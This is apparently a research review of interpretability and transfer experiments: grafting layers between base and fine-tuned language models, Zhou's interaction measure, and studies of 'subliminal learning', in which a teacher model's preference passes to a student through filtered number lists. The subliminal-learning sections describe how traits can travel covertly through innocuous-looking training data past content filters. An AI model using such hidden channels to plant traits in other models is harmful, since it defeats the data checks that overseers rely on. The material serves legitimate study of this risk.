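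For the transplants, Parra used one story model as the donor and one model of each code type as a recipient, and read the activations at block 9. When Parra replaced all 12 blocks but kept the recipient's own embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens and positions at the start of the model), the Python, C and machine-code recipients stayed near r = 0.07 and the assembly recipient fell to −0.01. When Parra also copied the donor's embeddings, every recipient reached the donor's level of 0.114 with only the first four blocks replaced. With all 12 replaced, the match is trivial because the recipient is then a copy of the donor.

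The donor's embeddings alone did not reproduce its score, so the effect is not located in the embeddings. The blocks and embeddings had to fit together. The mismatch must have been on the input side, because everything after the embeddings came from the donor, and the new regression Parra fitted to each hybrid could adjust to any rotation of the activations it read. Because Parra refitted the regression, the result with four blocks doesn't show that the recipient's later blocks used what the donor's blocks supplied. The residual stream may have carried it past them to the regression.

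It is unclear whether the code models' embeddings held the right information in the wrong coordinates or lacked it altogether. Parra points out that a failed transplant without a trained connecting layer can't distinguish between these explanations. Missing information is plausible for the machine-code model, since its training text contained only 1% of the distinct words in the test sentences. But the blocks also failed with the Python model, whose training text contained 98% of those words, though mostly as names and strings in programs. When Parra replaced single blocks, only two of 360 comparisons showed a reliable change, and those two changes went in opposite directions. He doesn't conclude that single blocks carry no information, because each had to work with another model's coordinates.

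### What a change of coordinates can repair

If reordering or rotating a component makes a failed transplant work, then the recipient had suitable inputs for it and could use its outputs, so the first failure was not evidence against the component. This result distinguishes mismatched coordinates from a lack of support by other trained parts, which had identical scores in the word-counting table. It doesn't show that the component is a localized mechanism, because a component that only triggers the behaviour may also need to be reordered or rotated.

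This reasoning assumes that the translation added nothing specific to the behaviour. Permutation matching satisfies the assumption best because it uses only the weights of the two base models. It also had the smallest gain in the comparison by Son and colleagues, at 1.55 points over the untouched recipient. The methods with larger gains all used examples from the task, and adapters trained on the task can contribute still more of the behaviour themselves. The evidence that task vectors contain something a separately trained model can use is therefore good for small gains but less certain for large ones.

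A transplant that still fails after alignment is also inconclusive, because the alignment may be imperfect. Finding the best reordering of a whole network is computationally intractable, so Rinaldi and colleagues approximate it, and reordering can't correct a rotation.

A component can also fail because the recipient has discarded information that the component needs. Bürgin and colleagues stress that networks can agree on the inputs they actually receive and differ on others. Suppose the donor from the two-unit example, which computes relu(x1) − relu(x2), only receives positive numbers with x1 at least as large as x2. A recipient with a single hidden unit, relu(x1 − x2), gives the same answer on all of these inputs. Its hidden unit has the value 2 for both (3, 1) and (5, 3). If a researcher adds a component from the donor that reads the hidden units and reports x1, it has to output 3 in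 the first case and 5 in the second. No reordering, rotation or other function of the recipient's hidden unit can recover x1, because the unit has the same value in both cases.

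## Why can a component fail in a close relative of its donor?

Fine-tuning usually changes a base model's weights only slightly. The hidden units stay in the same order and the residual stream keeps roughly the same axes, so a researcher can move layers between the base and fine-tuned models without first reordering units or rotating axes. *Represented but misread* joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other at many depths in two such pairs, and every hybrid still wrote fluent text.

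Layers that train together co-adapt, meaning that they come to depend on details of one another's outputs. A layer can therefore lose its effect when the layers around it come from a different version of the model, even though the two versions share an ancestor. The component in the word-counting example that needs other trained parts is a case of this.

The classic evidence comes from image classifiers. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, trained an eight-layer network to recognize 500 kinds of object with 62.5% accuracy. They then copied its first one to seven layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from random starting weights on the same images. With one or two copied layers, the new network did as well as the original. It did worse with three to six, especially with four or five, and nearly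 matched the original with seven.

Once the copied lower layers were frozen, gradient descent didn't find a good set of upper layers again. The original upper layers were such a set, since they had reached 62.5% from exactly the same outputs, so missing information can't explain the drop. Mismatched coordinates can't explain it either, because the new upper layers trained on the frozen layers' outputs and could adjust to any coordinates. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers train too, the drop disappeared.

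This control changed the interpretation of the main experiment, in which the copied layers came from a network trained on 500 other kinds of object. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly and deeper ones did worse. Lost co-adaptation explained most of the loss at layers three to five, and specificity to the original task dominated only at layers six and seven. Without the control, the whole loss would have looked like a sign of specificity.

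In a transplant, the recipient usually gets no further training, so co-adaptation could do more damage than it did in the 2014 experiment. But a base model and its fine-tune have far more in common than a trained set of layers and a random one. The experiment didn't measure how large the problem is between a base model and its fine-tune.

### The four-cell test

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measures it by cutting both models at the same depth and recombining the halves. The early layers of either the base B or the fine-tune D process the text up to the cut, and the late layers of either model finish the job. That gives four combinations. If Y(U, L) is the score with early layers from U and late layers from L, then

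Δ_B = Y(B, D) − Y(B, B)

Δ_D = Y(D, D) − Y(D, B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

Δ_B is how much the fine-tune's late layers add when they receive the base model's states, and Δ_D is how much they add when they receive the fine-tune's own. The interaction, C, is the difference between the two.

In the word-counting example, C is the amount a component adds in the donor minus the amount it adds in the recipient. A self-contained mechanism adds 0.9 in either model, so C is 0. A component that needs other trained parts adds 0.9 in the donor and nothing in the recipient, so C is +0.9. A redundant component adds nothing in the donor, because the second counter counts the words anyway, but it adds 0.9 in the recipient, so C is −0.9. C can't distinguish a trigger from a self-contained mechanism, since both give 0, or mismatched coordinates from a need for other trained parts, since both give +0.9.

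We can see what C measures by treating the late layers as a weighted sum of the state they receive. Suppose the base's early layers produce the state (3, 0) and the fine-tune's produce (3, 2), so fine-tuning has added something to the second number. The base's late layers ignore both numbers, while the fine-tune's late layers add them together. The base then scores 0, the fine-tune scores 5, the fine-tune's late layers score 3 on the base's state, and the base's late layers score 0 on the fine-tune's state. Δ_B is 3, Δ_D is 5, and C is 2. For any late layers of this simple kind,

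C = (w_D − w_B) · (u_D − u_B)

where u is the state at the cut and w holds the weights of the late layers. C is large only if the change in the late layers reads what the change in the early layers writes. If the fine-tune's late layers read only the first number, they would add 3 in both models and C would be 0, so a large change in the late layers need not depend on the early ones.

The formula is symmetric in the two halves, even for real late layers, which are not weighted sums. A positive C is therefore as much a sign that the early change depends on the late one as that the late change depends on the early one.

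Zhou runs both models on the same prompt, taking the most likely next token at each step, until their tokens first differ. Y is the logit of the fine-tune's token minus the logit of the base's token. Each increase of one in Y multiplies the odds of the fine-tune's token against the base's by about 2.7. All four combinations use the fine-tune's final normalization and output matrix, so only the layers differ. Zhou checked the procedure by putting each model's own states back into that model, which reproduced the original scores exactly.

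### Fine-tunes of the same base

Late layers can learn a lot in fine-tuning without depending much on the early layers trained alongside them. OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, is an example. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits to the base model's states, which multiplies the odds by about 31, and 3.28 to its own. C was −0.15, with an interval that included zero, so this large effect hardly needed OpenMath2's own early layers. C can't distinguish new mathematical skill in the late layers from better use of what the base model already computes.

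Zhou also compared seven fine-tunes of this base on the same 1,400 prompts, which covered factual questions, reasoning, formatting, conversation and safety. The three Tulu models come from successive stages of a single training process.

| Fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B | C (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.42 to 0.50 |
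| R1-Distill | 1.39 | 1.27 to 1.51 |
| Meta Instruct | 1.57 | 1.45 to 1.69 |
| Hermes-3 | 1.65 | 1.56 to 1.74 |
| Tulu, after preference training | 1.73 | 1.64 to 1.83 |
| Tulu, final | 2.20 | 2.09 to 2.32 |

The spread could come from differences in training data, method or amount of training, but not from differences in architecture or in the original order of the hidden units, because all seven models descend from one base. C rises at each stage of Tulu, but Zhou doesn't attribute the increase to any one training method. On these prompts, OpenMath2's late layers had a larger effect when given the base's states than when given OpenMath2's own. By analogy with the redundant word counter, OpenMath2's early layers may already have made part of the change that its late layers make.

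Further training alone does not make C positive. Zhou trained one copy of the same base on more code and another on more biomedical text. The models' loss on unseen text from their domain fell by 4.66% and 4.81%, but C on the common prompts was −0.002 and +0.018. The biomedical model's C was 0.283 on biomedical prompts, so a value near zero on one set of prompts may not hold on another. Both training runs were small compared with those that produced the released assistants.

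Positive values of C seem to be common among assistants. Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 prompts. C averaged 1.68 and ranged from 1.25 for Llama to 2.53 for Mistral. The 95% interval for the average, 1.60 to 1.76, is narrow because it reflects variation between prompts but not between model families, so a sixth family could easily fall outside it.

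On average, the late layers of these five assistants added 2.44 logits when run on their own model's states but only 0.76, about 31% as much, when run on the base's. The fine-tune's token became the top choice in 51% of cases when the late layers followed the fine-tune's own early layers, and in 22% when they followed the base's. Testing these late layers only in the base would therefore greatly underestimate their effect in the donor.

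### Checks on the interaction

Mismatched coordinates could also make C positive. To test this, Zhou fitted a rotation between the base model's states and the fine-tune's on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. The average C was 1.609 before the rotation and 1.615 after it. One rotation of the whole residual stream therefore explains none of the effect, though the test would miss a change of coordinates that is not a rotation or that varies between kinds of prompt. C also stayed positive at every cut Zhou tried, from 40% of the way through the network to the final layer.

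The choice of token matters more. The difference between two models is unusually visible at their first disagreement, so measuring there may exaggerate C. At randomly chosen later disagreements, C was 56% as large. When Zhou scored the same two tokens at an earlier position, before the models disagreed, only 3% of the effect remained. The published values therefore apply to points where the models diverge and would overstate the dependence at an average token.

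These disagreements can affect the final answer. On school mathematics problems, Zhou found the first meaningful disagreement between the fine-tune and the base, forced one model's token or the other's, and let the fine-tune write the rest. Meta Instruct reached the correct answer 74.9% of the time after its own token and 71.7% after the base's. For the final Tulu model, the figures were 80.9% and 78.4%. Because the fine-tune wrote the rest of each answer by itself, the experiment doesn't show how well a hybrid would answer.

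### The same answers, requested by an invented code

The released models differ in too many ways to show why C varies, so Zhou trained pairs of fine-tunes that differed in one respect. Each training example contained a short problem whose answer had to be in one of four forms: plain, reversed, JSON or XML. In each pair, one fine-tune's examples specified the form with an ordinary instruction, and the other's used an invented code such as "DAX". Both fine-tunes had the same problems, target responses and training settings, with 1,928 examples each.

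The base model's early layers can already process a request for JSON, so the trained late layers may be able to work from the base's states. But the base has no learned meaning for the code "DAX". If the early layers learn that meaning in training, the late layers will lose the information when they receive the base's states instead. This outcome was plausible but not guaranteed, because the late layers can still attend to the code's position and could have learned its meaning themselves.

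Zhou trained three pairs on Qwen3-4B and three on Llama-3.1-8B, each with a different random seed, and tested them on 468 new cases from 117 problems. Every fine-tuned model used the requested form at least 99.8% of the time. Here Y compared the first token of the correct response with the base model's strongest alternative.

| Pair of fine-tunes | C, plain instruction | C, invented code | Increase |
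|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first pair | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen, second pair | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen, third pair | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama, first pair | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama, second pair | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama, third pair | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The average increase was 5.56 logits on Qwen (95% interval 3.07 to 9.47) and 4.18 on Llama (2.11 to 6.70). All six runs showed an increase, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect. Its size is much less certain because there were only three seeds per model and the increases varied threefold between them.

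Zhou describes the increase as greater dependence on the early layers, but this needs some care for Llama, where C was negative in all three runs with plain instructions and in two of the three with codes. In those two runs, the late layers still did more with the base's states than with their own, though by a smaller margin than with plain instructions. In terms of the toy cases, the code made the layers less redundant.

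Another of Zhou's measurements supports this reading. In models with the fine-tune's early layers, replacing the base's late layers with the trained ones made the correct token the top choice more often. This gain was 41 percentage points larger with codes than with plain instructions on Llama, and 53 points larger on Qwen. The complete fine-tunes all did the task about equally well, so the difference probably comes from the hybrids with trained early layers and the base's late layers. With plain instructions, those hybrids must often have ranked the correct token first already, so adding the trained late layers improved the results less.

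Zhou also changed the scoring during the study. At first, the alternative token came from the base's response to each fine-tune's own prompt, but the instruction and the code led to the same alternative in only 2 of 468 cases. Zhou sensibly switched to the base's strongest alternative on a shared prompt that contained neither the instruction nor the code, and rescored the one run that had used the old version. Scoring the correct token alone avoids the problem. By that score, the increase was 4.13 logits on Llama but only 2.15 on Qwen (interval 0.06 to 5.05). More than half of the Qwen effect therefore depends on how the alternative token's logit changed.

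The experiment covers two models and one simple task, so it doesn't show that every new kind of request has this effect. But it shows that two fine-tunes can learn the same responses and still differ in how their late layers depend on their early ones. A researcher therefore can't tell from the donor's behaviour alone whether its late layers will work in the base.

### When one half makes up for the other

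Co-adapted layers can also work against each other. In *Represented but misread*, the hybrids had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. A score of 0 is chance, and a negative score means the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. On textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus scored 0.43 and its fine-tune scored −0.04, so fine-tuning had removed this ability.

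The base's first 8 layers combined with the fine-tune's other 24 scored 0.59, while the fine-tune's first 8 combined with the base's other 24 scored −0.50. The fine-tune's early layers were enough to cause the loss, and its late layers seem to have repaired part of it. Replacing the base's late layers with the fine-tune's raised the score by 0.46 when the early layers came from the fine-tune and by 0.16 when they came from the base. Grafting only the early layers therefore overshoots, with a recovery score of about 2, because the recipient lacks the late layers that offset part of the loss.

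This interpretation is tentative. The scores are close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder many texts. On a control task about factual statements, which fine-tuning had barely affected, the Apertus hybrids stayed within 0.02 of the range between the two original models. But the models did well on that task, so it was less sensitive to disturbance. On short chat messages, no hybrid fell outside that range. Putting the fine-tune's first 8 layers into the base moved its score only from −0.23 to −0.31, compared with −0.73 for the full fine-tune, and it took 16 layers to reproduce the effect.

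### A null result on carrying

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the same kind of dependence and did not find it. Dalton compared an Olmo-3 model after supervised fine-tuning with the final version, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning. Dalton asked whether the two represent the carry in an addition differently, so that the late layers of one could not use a carry signal from the early layers of the other.

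The test used pairs of addition problems where a given column receives a carry in only one of the two. While a model worked through the first problem, Dalton replaced its internal states at the eight tokens before that column's calculation with states from the second problem. If those states contain the carry, the late layers should shift towards the digit that the second problem's carry would produce. Dalton measured how much that digit's log-odds changed, then subtracted the effect of moving states between models on the same problem, to control for general disruption.

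At layer 27, the shifts in nats, the same units as Zhou's logit differences, were:

| Source of the states | Late layers after supervised fine-tuning | Late layers of the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Model after supervised fine-tuning | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Final model | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The interaction, calculated in the same way as C, was −0.025, with a 95% interval from −0.084 to 0.030. At layer 28 it was −0.058, with an interval from −0.126 to 0.005.

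These estimates come from only 15 problem pairs, each used in both directions, but taken at face value they rule out a large interaction. If each model's late layers could read only that model's own carry signal, the two matched combinations would keep their shifts of 0.29 and 0.27, the two crossed ones would fall to 0, and the interaction would be 0.56. The upper end of the interval is about a twentieth of that. The interval is narrow because the same problems appear in all four combinations, so much of the variation between problems cancels out.

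Fifteen pairs can't rule out a dependence that occurs only in some problems. If it affected one pair in ten, a random sample of 15 would contain no such pair about 21% of the time. This sample also wasn't random, because Dalton started with 128 pairs and kept only those in which both written solutions were complete and had a clear point at which to make the replacement. An interval calculated by resampling the 15 pairs can't account for kinds of problem that are missing from the sample.

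A more basic problem is that the replacement may not have moved the carry at all. On a separate set of 64 controlled problems, it shifted the digit by −0.006 nats in one model and −0.016 in the other, and it never produced the complete answer expected from a changed carry. Dalton therefore calls the results from the 15 pairs exploratory. If the replaced states don't contain a usable carry signal, the interaction will be close to zero even if the two models represent carrying very differently.

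## Does a behaviour pass through training data only between models with the same starting weights?

Distillation trains the recipient on the donor's outputs and copies none of the donor's components, so no component can end up in the wrong coordinates. Even so, some behaviours seemed to pass through training data only between copies of the same model, which suggested that the two models must have the same starting weights. Later experiments that varied one difference between the models at a time cast doubt on this.

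Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their donor, or teacher, was a language model with a system prompt telling it that it loved owls. They had it continue lists of numbers, discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. This copy, the recipient or student, then favoured owls when asked about its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but much less consistent with open models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference did not transfer at all when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and a Qwen model was the student.

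### The gradient argument

Cloud and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes it, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initialization in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simple version of the argument takes a few lines.

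Suppose both models start with weights θ, and fine-tuning on the trait moves the teacher to θ + d. If d is small, the teacher's outputs on some unrelated input change by about J d, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output. The student is still at θ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves it by

Δ = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

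d · Δ = η |J d|²

which can't be negative, because it is a square. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the input is about, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs for that input. If the teacher's own change was a gradient step that strengthened the trait, the student's step strengthens it too.

The derivation assumes small changes, plain gradient descent, and a student that sees the teacher's full outputs rather than a filtered sample of them. Adam, a common optimizer, rescales the step for each weight separately, which can make the overlap negative. The derivation also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In the owl experiment only the prompt had changed, though Cloud and colleagues repeated it with fine-tuned teachers.

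Most importantly, the argument gives a guarantee for models with the same starting weights and says nothing definite about other models. A toy model with two weights, p and q, illustrates this. Let p be the strength of the trait and p × q the number that the model writes. The teacher starts at (1, 1) and fine-tuning moves it to (1.1, 1), so it now writes 1.1. Three students that all write 1 then train until they write 1.1:

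| Student's starting weights | Weights after training | Change in trait |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as for the teacher | (1.05, 1.05) | +0.05 |
| (0.5, 2) | (0.55, 2.01) | +0.05 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1.05, −1.05) | −0.05 |

The second student starts from different weights than the first but gains as much of the trait, while the third moves away from it. Shared starting weights are therefore sufficient for the transfer here, but not necessary.

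"Starting weights" can mean the weights at which fine-tuning begins or the random weights a model had before pretraining, usually called the initialization. In the argument, the term has the first meaning, so the teacher and student must come from the same pretrained base model. Two models with the same initialization can still have very different weights when fine-tuning begins.

### Changing one difference at a time

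Tang and colleagues used families of small models in which these differences can be separated. Most experiments used versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters that differ in initialization, the order of the pretraining data, or both. Versions of OLMo with about a billion parameters added differences in the pretraining corpus.

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one particular animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the student trained on 10,000 of these lists, after filtering, through a LoRA adapter. A control student trained in the same way on numbers from the teacher's base model. For most pairs of models, they combined ten teachers with 30 to 56 sets of student training settings. They counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any of that pair's controls.

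| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same base model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, only initialization shared | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, only data order shared | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, neither shared | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same base model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, only initialization shared | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
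| OLMo, only corpus shared | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, neither shared | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia, 160M and 410M parameters | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row of the table has far more successes than chance would produce. Among Pythia models that share neither initialization nor data order, 19% of students were above every control. By chance alone, that share would exceed about 2% only one time in twenty. So none of the properties in the table has to be shared for a behaviour to transfer.

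But the median gains exclude students that failed to beat the controls, so a typical student from a different base model gained very little. Sharing a base model was still a large advantage. Sharing only an initialization was a smaller advantage in Pythia, where it increased the dog preference by about 8 points more than sharing only the data order did. In OLMo, it made no detectable difference.

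Sharing an initialization and data order did not give models the full advantage of sharing a base model. Tang and colleagues kept both the same when they retrained Pythia-160M, but used 8 GPUs instead of 32, which changes the rounding errors. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders.

The study also found a problem with three of the released Pythia models, which were labelled as having different initializations from the original. Their weights differed from the original's at step 0 but matched them exactly by step 1, so something had reset the weights. Anyone who trusted the labels would have wrongly counted transfer between these models as transfer across initializations. Tang and colleagues trained replacements for the comparison.

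### Failures in one direction

Of the 15 pairs of different OLMo models, 12 showed significant transfer. The other three all had the same teacher, a model pretrained on a corpus called Dolma 1.7. One of those three had a student pretrained on another corpus, DCLM, but transfer from the DCLM model to the Dolma model succeeded. The difference in corpus is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the failure by itself, and it must also matter which model is the teacher.

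A second kind of distillation gave similar one-way failures. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, a filter removed those that named an animal, and the student trained on the rest to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The teachers had learned a preference for bears from synthetic documents. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of models that differed in size or family. In all four failures, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least a billion parameters. As a teacher, Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

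These successes are weaker evidence for subliminal transfer than the number experiments, because the teacher's probabilities include its raised probability for the word "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison. There was still some transfer between copies of Pythia-160M, but almost none from Pythia-160M to the 410M model.

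Transfer can also be weak between models with identical starting weights. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment with checkpoints saved during Pythia's pretraining. At early checkpoints, the teachers chose the right animal almost every time, but students from the same checkpoint gained little. When they paired every teacher checkpoint with every student checkpoint, a simple product described the results well:

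transfer ≈ (teacher's ability to transmit) × (student's ability to acquire)

The teacher's ability to teach multiplied by the student's ability to learn accounted for 85% to 97% of the variation in 13 sets of Pythia results. The two abilities developed at different times during training. The checkpoint at step 85,000, for example, was a better teacher than student. The product is small if either ability is weak, so a weak result for one pair doesn't show whether the teacher or the student is responsible.

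### A skill that did not cross model families

In an experiment on letter counting, Dubiński and colleagues found transfer between models with the same base, but none between families. They fine-tuned a Qwen3.6 model to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% after training on these answers, while its control scored 26.6%. When both the teacher's and the student's adapters changed only the attention weights, the student reached 59.8%.

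A student from another family, Nemotron-3-Nano, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

This result doesn't contradict the successes with Pythia and OLMo, since those show only that transfer between different models is possible. It is also weak evidence that the starting weights caused the failure. The test had 11 equally common answers, so a model that always gave the same number would score 9.1%. Nemotron could therefore barely do the task at first, whereas the Qwen student had some ability for the training to strengthen.

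In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which its base model could not do. A student from the same base model learned the answer format from the teacher's sampled text, but its predictions explained none of the variation in the outputs. When the student trained on the teacher's token probabilities instead, its predictions explained 38% of the variation. The Nemotron student also lacked its teacher's skill and trained on sampled text, so it might have failed even with a teacher from its own base model, though the tasks differ.

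### Adapters and context

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They always used the same base model for teacher and student and varied the rank of the student's adapter. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both effects were weaker at much lower or higher ranks. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

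Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student, trained with Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that prompt was present and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, close to the baseline of 8.9%. Switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for the animals tested this way. A difference between the training and test prompts could therefore be mistaken for an incompatibility between models.

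Tang and colleagues agree only in part. In their experiments, full fine-tuning with AdamW, a version of Adam, did not transfer the preference at any of eight learning rates. Full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent did, though less strongly than LoRA and with some damage to the student's general language modelling. Transfer therefore doesn't require an adapter, and "artifact" seems too strong. The gradient argument doesn't cover Adam, so it is consistent with the difference between the optimizers, but it doesn't explain why Adam works well with LoRA.

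Training settings can determine whether a model appears capable of subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 students chose the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. Hadley and Gultepe trained on 30,000 number lists instead of 10,000 and searched for good training settings, which may explain the disagreement.

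### The teacher as a random network

Hadley and Gultepe think that a shared initialization is required. On their account, the connection between a preference for owls and writing certain numbers is meaningless and comes from accidental structure in the weights. It is as if the teacher were a random network that turns each preference into an arbitrary pattern of numbers. Only a student with the same accidental structure could recover the preference from the pattern.

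To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the connection depended on learned associations, noise should have weakened it, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This is good evidence that accidental structure contributes. However, the teacher and student always had identical weights, so the experiment didn't test whether the preference could pass between different initializations. They inferred that it could not, but the results from Pythia and OLMo contradict that inference.

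Most of the signal may depend on accidental features of one model, with a smaller part common to many models. That would explain both sets of results, including why transfer is so much stronger within a base model. The random-network account also predicts that small changes to the number lists, such as shuffling, would destroy the signal, as earlier studies found in larger models. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher chose each number first. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer within Pythia models but only 5% to 36% within OLMo models, so the account may suit some models better than others.

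### What the first failure could not show

GPT-4.1 and Qwen differ in starting weights, training data, architecture and tokenizer. The failed transfer between them could equally be due to any of these differences, or to a poor choice of training settings. The gradient argument made the starting weights seem a more likely cause, but it covers only models that start from the same weights, so it gave no reason to expect failure between models that don't.

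A few attempts between different models could easily miss a real effect. Only 14% of the students in the Pythia–OLMo comparison beat every control, so a researcher who tried one combination of settings and applied that strict standard would have seen a failure about 86% of the time. Short training runs could miss it too. Transfer within a Pythia base model peaked after 3,750 to 12,500 steps, but average transfer between different Pythia models was still rising at 25,000. Tang and colleagues also measured exact probabilities, which can reveal a one-percentage-point gain that a modest number of sampled answers would miss.

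Tang and colleagues did not test model families with incompatible tokenizers. Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenizers, and the other pairs of families also had compatible ones. Tokenizers can split numbers differently, so a mismatch might still explain why number lists from GPT-4.1 had no effect on Qwen. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, but prose can carry more meaning than lists of numbers.

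A simpler test for Nemotron would be to train a Nemotron teacher to count letters, then train a Nemotron student on its answers. If that student also gained nothing, there would be no need to attribute the failure to the difference between Qwen and Nemotron.

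## How can an incompatible recipient be told from a component that does not carry the behaviour?

A failed transplant is strong evidence that the component does not carry the behaviour, but only if the recipient was probably compatible with it. Researchers can compare the donor and recipient before the transfer to look for signs of incompatibility. If the transplant then fails, they can run controls that each rule out one reason why a component that carries the behaviour might still fail to transfer it.

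### Comparing the models before the transfer

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. To use it for a graft, a researcher runs both models on the same texts and records their activations at the boundary, where the recipient's own layers start to read the output of the transplanted ones. Let H be one model's activations, with a row for each text and the average row subtracted. The table K = HHᵀ then holds the similarity of every pair of texts in that model. CKA compares the donor's table with the recipient's:

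CKA = (sum of K_D × K_R over all entries) / (size of K_D × size of K_R)

where the size of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means that the two tables match apart from an overall scale.

CKA is unaffected by rotations and reorderings of the hidden values, because these don't change how similar two texts' hidden values are to each other. The two-unit networks from the coordinate example hold the same hidden values in opposite orders, so their CKA is exactly 1, yet grafting the donor's first layer into the recipient changed the output from 2 to −2. A high CKA therefore doesn't show that a raw transplant will work, although it suggests that aligning the coordinates might help.

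In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) tested whether CKA predicts if a graft will succeed. Han made donors by disturbing chosen layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B to varying degrees, then moved those layers into a fresh copy of the model. The boundary CKA ranged from 0.31 to 1.00. Han counted a graft as successful if the resulting model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the original's.

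Of 135 grafts, 64% succeeded. Grafts with low CKA almost always failed. If we pick one successful and one failed graft at random, the successful one has the higher CKA about 79% of the time. But grafts near the output, such as those of layers 20 and 21 of 24, failed even at a CKA of about 1.00.

Han's explanation is that layers close to the output amplify small mismatches. CKA may also have missed the mismatch, because it gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, while the output can depend on a direction in which they vary little. A rotation is an unlikely cause, since the donors started as copies of the recipient and shared its coordinates.

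Using disturbed copies limits what the study can show about compatibility. If a graft included every layer Han disturbed, the grafted model was identical to the donor, so the donor would have failed the same test. A low CKA here suggests that the component was damaged, but it doesn't measure how often a healthy component fails in an unsuitable recipient. There was also no new behaviour to acquire, so success meant only that the recipient kept working.

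A neuron rejection rate measures compatibility with a trial transplant. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CNT*, replace a random 10% of the recipient's weights with the donor's weights from the same places. They compare the recipient's next-token probabilities before and after using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they move apart. The rejection rate is the average over several random selections and many texts:

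rejection rate = average KL(recipient before ‖ recipient after)

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the recipient, the rate was 0.0065 for the Llama 3 base model and 0.0254 for the Llama 3.1 base model. A 50–50 choice between two tokens would have to become about 56–44 to give a KL divergence of 0.0065, and about 61–39 to give 0.0254. When Zhao and colleagues then transplanted a small set of weights chosen for a particular behaviour, the donor with the lower rate transferred the behaviour better and left the recipient more than two points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

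Another recipient, Yi-1.5-6B, had a rejection rate of 0.043, compared with an average of 0.013 for the other models. It lost 6.21 points on MMLU after its transplant, while four others lost an average of 0.17. This fits the idea that a high rejection rate predicts damage, but the evidence comes from only one model.

Unlike CKA, the rejection rate is sensitive to coordinates. A copy of the recipient with its hidden units in another order would have a CKA of 1 but probably a high rejection rate, because the swapped weights would land among units with other functions. But swapping scattered weights breaks up every component they come from, so a high rate doesn't show that an intact, aligned component would fail. A low rate may just mean that the two models have nearly the same weights. Zhao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 77% between the rejection rate and the distance between the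 models' weights, and they suggest using that distance as a substitute that takes less compute.

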